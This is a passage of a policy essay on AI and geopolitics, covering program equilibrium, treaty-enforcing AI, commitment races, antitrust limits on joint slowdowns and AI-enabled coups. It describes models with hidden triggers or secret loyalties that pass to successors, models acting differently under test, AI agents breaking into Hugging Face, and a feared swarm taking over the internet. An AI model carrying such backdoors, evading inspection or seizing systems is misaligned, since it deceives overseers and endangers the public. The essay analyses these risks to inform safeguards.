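If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The logic can prove this conditional just from how the programs work. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. The programs don't need to have the same text or even use the same programming language.

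Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since FairBot could exploit that program. Their PrudentBot exploits it but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. A state that followed PrudentBot's strategy would exploit a rival that disarmed unconditionally.

Small changes in design can reverse the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies that can search through long enough proofs will defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that both defect. If the program can search only very short proofs, it cooperates even with an opponent that always defects. A diplomat could easily choose this program over FairBot by mistake, because it sounds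 more generous.

Language models can already write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted programs that received the opponent's code as input. In two-player games, they developed ways to analyse that code and adapted their strategies to it. This is encouraging, but analysing a short program is much easier than predicting what a superintelligence will do. Payne's crisis games, in which models could not inspect each other and never chose a concession, were closer to how rival states deal with each other today.

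### When the code can change

These results assume that the program a state shows its rival is the one that later makes the decisions. With the payoffs above, a state caught secretly replacing the peaceful program with one that delegates would get 3, so it would gain from the switch on average only if the chance of the rival not noticing in time was more than 60 percent. But if success brought lasting dominance worth 50, a 7 percent chance would be enough.

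Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed simple, elegant systems that could read each other's source code. A modern model, however, contains billions or trillions of numbers, and an inspector who has all of them may still not know how the model will behave. It might behave peacefully until a certain date or until it receives a secret phrase. Its owner could also retrain it cheaply after the inspection, or keep a second model that no inspector has seen.

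An AI's controllability makes its promises less credible. A rival can rely on a promise only if the state or firm that controls the AI cannot withdraw it, so the AI has to be less controllable in that respect.

### Building an AI that keeps a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes one way rivals could use AI to enforce an agreement. Each state would keep its own AI agents but design them to refuse any order that would break a particular treaty. This would also prevent an agent from secretly breaking the treaty to benefit its government. A state could still cheat by using human soldiers or AI without this restriction.

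*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative post, suggests that rivals could enforce an agreement with an AI that controls weapons and can punish whoever breaks it. The post compares this to the American states giving control of military force to a federal government. Rivals could build the AI together, perhaps in a laboratory like the one that *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes both countries support.

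**Agreeing on the text.** Diplomats often use vague words so that both governments can sign, but an AI has to decide what those words mean. *Treaty-Following AI* gives an example of how this could work. The AI looks for a clause that its planned action might breach, considers the possible interpretations, and refuses if the chance of a breach is above an agreed limit. If the limit is 5 percent and the AI considers 1,000 actions that each have a 4 percent chance of being a breach, it would take all of them, and about 40 would be breaches.

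Today's models are fairly good at legal writing. Anonymous AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup international law competition received average to superior scores, though judges found the legal analysis weak. A superintelligence should do much better. But if two governments deliberately left a question open in a treaty, legal skill alone could not settle it, so the treaty would also need a court or panel that both accepted.

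Nobody can yet train a model to follow a rule reliably. Users find ways around models' refusals, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Models' explanations can also be misleading. Some models described the correct method for identifying customary international law, but questioning showed that they had not used it.

If superintelligence can be controlled, developers could presumably make it follow the treaty. They would still have to ensure it never helped build a successor without the same restriction. Useful research could also lead to new weapons, even if the AI refused to design weapons itself. Banning all such research would prevent this, but it would mean giving up too much to be attractive.

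*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the rivals' own AIs could work together to train an AI that enforces their agreements, and could inspect each other's weights. They might do this in the kind of jointly verified data centre that Harack describes, which could run computations without exposing private data. But either side could sabotage the training, and the inspection tools would themselves need inspecting. The side with better AI might also hide a flaw that the other's AI could not find.

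The post replies that agreement doesn't require certainty, only enough evidence to make the deal better than the alternative. This is true, but the figures above show that it could take a lot of evidence. When cheating might win lasting dominance, even a 10 percent chance of getting away with it can be too high.

Two governments could jointly hold the weights of the AI that enforces their agreement, so that neither could change or replace it without the other's key. One of them might still seize the building that houses it or cut off its power. To prevent this, the AI would need enough force to resist either government, and then people might be unable to stop it if it made a mistake. If each state instead restricted its own AI, thousands of agents would be running on computers that the state controlled, and one department could give a forbidden task to another department's unrestricted AI.

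Friedman objects that monitoring cannot explain why states would keep accepting an agreement as their leaders and relative power change. An enforcer that neither side could replace would solve this by removing their choice. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that leaders will accept losing that choice because they will already trust AI with much of their armed forces and economy, and their AI will explain why the deal is better than war. One commenter worried that, as the stakes rose, someone would attack before any deal was ready.

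### Races to commit, and credible threats

Program equilibrium can also support very unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their best to punish it. In the game between two states, that minimum is 3. Programs could therefore sustain a bargain in which state A delegates half the time and state B always keeps people in charge, which gives A 7 on average and B 3.5.

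Suppose A publishes a program that demands this outcome and always delegates if B refuses. B gets 3.5 by accepting and at most 3 by refusing, so it accepts. But B would rather publish its own demand for 7 first. If both commit before reading the other's program, neither accepts, both carry out their threats, and each gets 3 instead of the 6 each could have had.

Fast AI could worsen this race to commit, because a state might bind itself within seconds. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, describes a similar "arms race" between AI assistants, in which those best able to commit get their way, possibly at other people's expense. States could agree to exchange drafts before any program becomes binding. They could also design their AI to ignore demands that a rival made before talks began, but this works only if the rival learns about the policy before making its demand.

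Technology that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Suppose a state threatens to do 50 units of damage unless its rival pays. If the rival thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the state will carry out the threat, it should pay at most 5. If an AI is certain to carry it out, the rival should be willing to pay almost 50. Extortion would become much more profitable. But if the rival had already bound itself never to pay, the AI would do the damage.

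A treaty could ban AI systems from making or carrying out such threats. Inspectors would then have to find every system capable of making them, including any that a state had secretly built to use after the treaty failed.

### Treaties that people can no longer change

A treaty-enforcing AI could give people more of the second level of control, the ability to choose restraint without being ruined by rivals. The general from the earlier example could take an hour to consider a strike if the enforcer stopped her enemy from exploiting the delay. But she would lose some of the first level of control, because she couldn't order the enforcer to stop.

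Permanently binding an AI to a treaty would be dangerous if the treaty contained a mistake. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that people often regard the ability to change an AI's goals as necessary for preventing accidents. The technology that made an AI respect other countries' sovereignty forever could also commit it to a much worse principle.

*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive and permanent ones, possibly very quickly, because everyone would rather settle a dispute than leave it open to future challenge. It acknowledges that the result would favour whoever held power at the time. A permanent settlement among the great powers of 1900, for example, would have protected their colonial empires. If AI systems served political leaders personally, those leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and make the division permanent.

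Letting the treaty expire would give later generations a chance to change it, but each side would prepare for the day it ended. Letting the two governments amend it together would avoid a fixed deadline, though the stronger government might pressure the weaker one to agree.

The safest version would probably limit the enforcer to a few tasks, such as blocking any strike for half an hour while officers consider it. The two governments could switch it off only by acting together, which would stop either from cancelling the agreement in a crisis but still let them correct a mistake that harmed both. The enforcer would not prevent a sudden shift in power, so they would still need limits on how quickly either side could improve its AI.

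## Restraining competing firms and keeping control from a few people

Governments would sign any treaty on how fast AI may improve, but in the United States private companies do most of the AI development. The federal government would have to restrain those companies, and the people giving the orders would also need limits on their power.

### How rivalry between firms differs

Firms face much the same temptation as states, because a company that delays a model while its competitors carry on may lose customers and staff. But firms in one country share a government that can make them all wait at once, while no authority can do this to the United States and China. For example, if three companies were due to finish their next models in March, April and May, a law requiring each to spend two more months on testing would move those dates to May, June and July, leaving the companies in the same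 order and just as far apart.

Firms also influence the government that regulates them. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The rule would be worth six times what it costs. But each company has reason to spend up to $1 billion fighting it, while few citizens would give up an evening to defend a $100 benefit.

The American government may not want its firms to wait, either. American law cannot slow a Chinese company, and the Trump administration wants American labs to stay ahead. In September, Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation and wondered why its leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

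### What binds American firms now

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to set up four layers of checks on their work, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger.

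State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anthropic backed all three laws, and Amodei called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws mostly require disclosure and do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

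The federal government has meanwhile found a stronger tool in its existing powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month described a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An analysis in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

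The withdrawal shows that the US government can overrule a leading AI company without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government can slow AI down, because a company barred from selling a model might still use it to build the next one, and an order against one company doesn't stop its competitors.

It also shows how much such power depends on trust. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. If officials hold back a model for reasons they keep secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they did so because the model was dangerous or because the company was out of favour. Officials could also let a company sell its model in exchange for something, such as a version that refuses fewer orders.

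### Anthropic's attempt to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work might greatly reduce the danger.

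His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's consent.

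In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider limits on pace. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones.

Anthropic also announced measures of its own, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse,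 and it is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because research continues while the training run waits. Staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and may start the run in January with a better method than they had in November. On these figures, the company has to delay training by two to three weeks for each day it postpones the danger.

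Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of how long customers may have to wait for the next model. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic gives up much less than six weeks of its research lead, so the world gains little time.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small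 improvement.

Short waits before using new models add up. Suppose, for example, that a new model takes 100 days to develop at today's speed, and each model doubles the speed of research. A company that uses every model immediately builds five in 194 days. If it has to wait 14 days before using each one, and works with older models in the meantime, five take 221 days. With a 60-day wait, they take 285 days. A fixed wait slows research most when progress is fastest. The 14-day wait doubles the fifth model's development time, because the company finishes that model before it may use the fourth.

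The 14 days are well short of what Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days before. A company could also weaken such a rule by releasing improvements in steps too small to count as an advance.

**Why Anthropic doesn't stop.** Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes people can build it safely. He also believes in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the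 whole field.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does. But this assumes that stopping would not change what anyone else does. If it might prompt a general slowdown with a 95 percent chance of going well, stopping would be the better bet if the chance of prompting one was above 57 percent. That seems a lot to expect from one company's example, and in Gan's model some kinds of restraint by the leader alone made the world less safe.

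The 80 percent figure is the weaker part of the argument, because every company can believe that it is the careful one. If they all believe this, none of them will stop.

Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic's success draws others into the race to superintelligence. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to reach an international deal, and resume, as slowly as possible, only if China was determined to race.

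Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other work for its chips anyway. Evaluators with employee-like access could check this. Currently, Anthropic itself decides whether its safety has improved enough to start in January.

Most of these arguments are about losing control of AI. Even without that risk, a speed limit would stop one company from pulling far ahead of its competitors and the government that regulates it.

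### Whether firms may agree to slow down together

A joint slowdown would spare each company the disadvantage of waiting alone, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop and release products.

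The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, a court has no agreement to condemn, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact carries the most risk because it would need promises, inspections and penalties to work, and a court would use these as proof of an agreement.

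Courts may not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage. If a slowdown took $1 a month off the value of 20 million subscriptions for a year, the companies could owe $720 million.

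*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests a way round this. A professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. A court might then weigh the rule's benefits, though the rule might still not survive. This approach suits a ban on dangerous practices better than a limit on speed, because the body's rules must not directly set output. Companies operating in Europe would also need to satisfy EU law, which bans anti-competitive agreements but allows exemptions, as *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) explains.

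On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably in public. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from such statements. Public support for a proposal seems to be weak evidence of a deal, but the suit gives every company a reason to say less about slowing down.

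Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one. Neither position has much political support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, and the administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss when to release models could easily go on to discuss prices.

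Felstead's preferred solution is for Congress to require every developer to stop at specified danger thresholds. This avoids the problem because obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The law would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary pact. Amodei wants any such law to let states go further and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability alone would not be enough, because a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

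### Ruling without people who might refuse

A law on the pace of development would not settle who may give a superintelligence orders. The third level of human control, a say for the public in what principals do, has always depended partly on rulers needing other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

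Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by making rulers less dependent on other people's cooperation. Suppose a president's illegal order has to pass through 100 officers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of blocking it by refusing. The order has a 0.6 percent chance of getting through. If obedient AI replaces all but five of the officers, the chance rises to 77 percent. AI could similarly replace the officials needed to falsify an election and workers who might strike. A ruler who no longer needs citizens' work also loses less by angering them.

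Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain such power. In the simplest, an institution builds AI that is openly loyal to the person at the top. An army of drones built to obey the commander-in-chief without question would surround the legislature if he ordered it to.

AI could also have secret loyalties. An executive or engineer at an AI company might train its models to serve him while they appear to serve their customers. If the army, the police and the tax office all bought those models, he could have agents in each of them. The army might believe that it controlled its superintelligence when in fact he did. If the models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

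Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's, and use it to design weapons, hack computers or plan a political campaign. They could end up with that access without anyone intending it. A company that holds back a new model to prevent misuse, as Anthropic is doing, protects the public from criminals but may leave its own leaders with a more capable system than anyone outside has. The longer a company uses a model internally without releasing it, the more it matters who inside may use it and for what.

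### Safeguards on the people in charge

**Refusing unlawful orders.** Developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, so that it took over the role of officers who refuse unlawful orders. This would give up some of the first level of control, because the system would no longer obey its principal in everything. It would also refuse some lawful orders by mistake. If an army gave its AI 1,000 lawful orders a day and the AI wrongly refused one in 1,000, it would block an average of one lawful order a day.

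Coups seldom look plainly illegal at the time. A president might declare an emergency, postpone an election and produce a legal opinion supporting both. The AI would have to decide whether to believe the opinion, and a rule to defer to the courts would fail if the president had already replaced the judges. The safeguard is also worth little if the person it restrains can order the system to be retrained.

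A state or firm could require several people to approve any change to the AI's instructions, or any order to use force domestically. Suppose five people hold keys and three must agree. If each has a 10 percent chance of supporting a seizure of power, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is 0.9 percent. The rule need not cause much delay. If each keyholder is available 90 percent of the time, at least three are available 99 percent of the time.

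The calculation fails if one person appoints all five keyholders, because they may then all support him. Keyholders should answer to different institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and the armed forces. A government could also buy its military AI from several companies, so a secret loyalty in one company's models would affect only part of the military.

Outside auditors could search models for secret loyalties and check records of who gave which orders. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would be well placed to do this, because they would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. But his essays have them check safety practices, and a company could pass every safety test while its chief executive kept private access to its best model. The evaluators would have to be instructed to check the conduct of the company's leaders too. Auditors would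 also need a way to report without going through those leaders, and they might still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

Ordinary people could have AI representatives that read every bill, explain how it would affect them, and negotiate or sue on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something like this as a partial remedy for gradual disempowerment. But companies and ministries would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. A company that spends $1 million on computing for a lawsuit can buy 10,000 times as much thinking as a citizen who spends $100.

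Citizens could narrow this gap by pooling their money, and their representatives might be much better than people at organising. A million citizens who gave $1 each would match the company. A government could also give every citizen a representative of equal ability and forbid anyone to buy a stronger one, but it would have to apply the ban to itself. Representatives can use only the rights their owners have. They would make it easier to vote, sue and protest, but a ruler with an obedient army could still ignore citizens who did these things. Representatives that came from the same few companies could also have secret loyalties.

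### Whether rivalry abroad weakens the safeguards

All these measures have drawbacks that would matter to a government at war. Refusals and shared keys cause delays, and auditors learn secrets. Giving more institutions access to the best AI prevents a few people from monopolising it, but also makes the AI easier to steal. If ten institutions have the model and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to a foreign spy, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is about 18 percent. A leader who wanted fewer checks could cite these drawbacks and might be partly right.

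A government can avoid many of the delays caused by requiring several people to approve an order if it treats domestic and foreign orders differently. One officer's approval might be enough to intercept an incoming missile, while using AI against people inside the country would require approval from three of five keyholders. Delaying a domestic order, such as one to arrest legislators, would seldom help a foreign enemy much. The distinction would be harder to keep if an enemy was sabotaging power stations from inside the country. A ruler could also invent such a threat, so the keyholders would need their own access to the evidence.

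Safeguards that depend on independent courts and legislatures would do little in a one-party state such as China. Senior officials there might still want to split authority over the AI, to protect themselves from a leader who could govern without them if he alone controlled it. They would have to insist on this split while he still needed their help.

Rivalry can also give a government a reason to accept limits on its own leader. If a president can break a treaty by giving one order to an obedient AI, other countries have to trust her and everyone who might replace her. Requiring the consent of people who answer to different institutions makes the promise more credible, and the country may get better terms in return.
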